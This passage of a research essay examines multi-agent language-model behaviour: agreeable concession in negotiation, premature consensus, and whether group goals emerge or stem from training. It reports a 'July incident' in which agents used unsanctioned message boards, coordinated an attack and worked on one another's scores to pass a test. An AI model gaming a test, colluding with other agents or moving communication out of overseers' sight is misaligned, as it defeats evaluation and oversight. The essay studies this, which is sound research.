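The character in the prompt seems to have mattered more than any general tendency to agree. The four characters who complied included a bereaved relative and an anxious saver, who may have had good reason to want an adviser. When a visitor agreed, the site agent got what it was trying to get, so the result satisfied at least one side.

Evidence from other tasks also supports the claim. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training models on people's ratings of their answers may teach them to give way even when they are supposed to be bargaining, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers. According to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), earlier researchers found that this tendency makes groups of models agree too soon and leaves them less accurate than a single model. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026)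 reports premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents at work and unstable answers in 834. In 1,053 of the premature cases, agents agreed because others did, or took the agreement as proof.

Agents that readily accept what a partner says can still fail to reach a decision as a group. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a single number when no agent had a stake in which number they chose. Even without saboteurs, the groups did not reliably agree, and larger groups did worse. When groups failed, it was usually because they stalled or ran out of time.

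### Emergent goals or trained dispositions?

When a group of language models ends up pursuing one goal, the goal may have emerged from their interactions, or each agent may have started with it because training gave them similar goals and dispositions. Most of the groups in these experiments consisted of copies of a single model, and copies in the same position are likely to pursue the same goal without influencing one another.

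Several facts about the July incident favour the second explanation. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. A general inclination to help peers could easily have come from this training, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

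Experiments also show how much models differ before they interact. Malenfant's agents responded very differently to the same payoffs depending on the model. Given the same instructions, some of Abrahamsson and colleagues' models always saved their results and others never did. Abrahamsson and colleagues also cite research in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models, which would be expected if success depended on shared habits.

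Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that members of a society need individual objectives, which they can pursue even against the interests of other members or the whole system. Many of the groups described above don't meet this standard. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of software have no such objectives. Lee and colleagues also consider individual objectives underdeveloped in Flint Ashery and colleagues' populations, because the agents there were otherwise identical. The agents in the July incident come closer, because each had its own task and could put it ahead of the group's work.

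Shared training cannot explain all of this behaviour, however. Two populations of the same model can settle on different letters, so the convention depends on which agents met and what they played. In the July incident, each agent's aim of passing came from the test, but the instructions did not include the joint projects, the division of labour or the attack. These developed as agents reported discoveries and others changed their plans in response. An agent working alone could not have recruited volunteers or inherited a predecessor's notes.

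People also bring learned dispositions to a group. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium of a coordination game, and call this a human form of data leakage. The villagers of Törbel had presumably learned to keep promises and resent cheats before they limited their cows, and we can still say that the limit emerged from the village. A trained willingness to cooperate rules out an emergent goal only if it already determines what the group will cooperate on.

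By that standard, the July agents did produce a collective goal, but mostly as a means to an end they already had. The test had given each of them a reason to want a passing score, and together they developed a common way of pursuing it. The agents that risked their own tasks are harder to classify. They worked for other agents' scores without being told to, but they may have learned to do so in training. Researchers could test this by repeating the situation, safely contained, with models that had never learned to collaborate, or by giving copies of one model tasks in which one agent's success meant another's failure.
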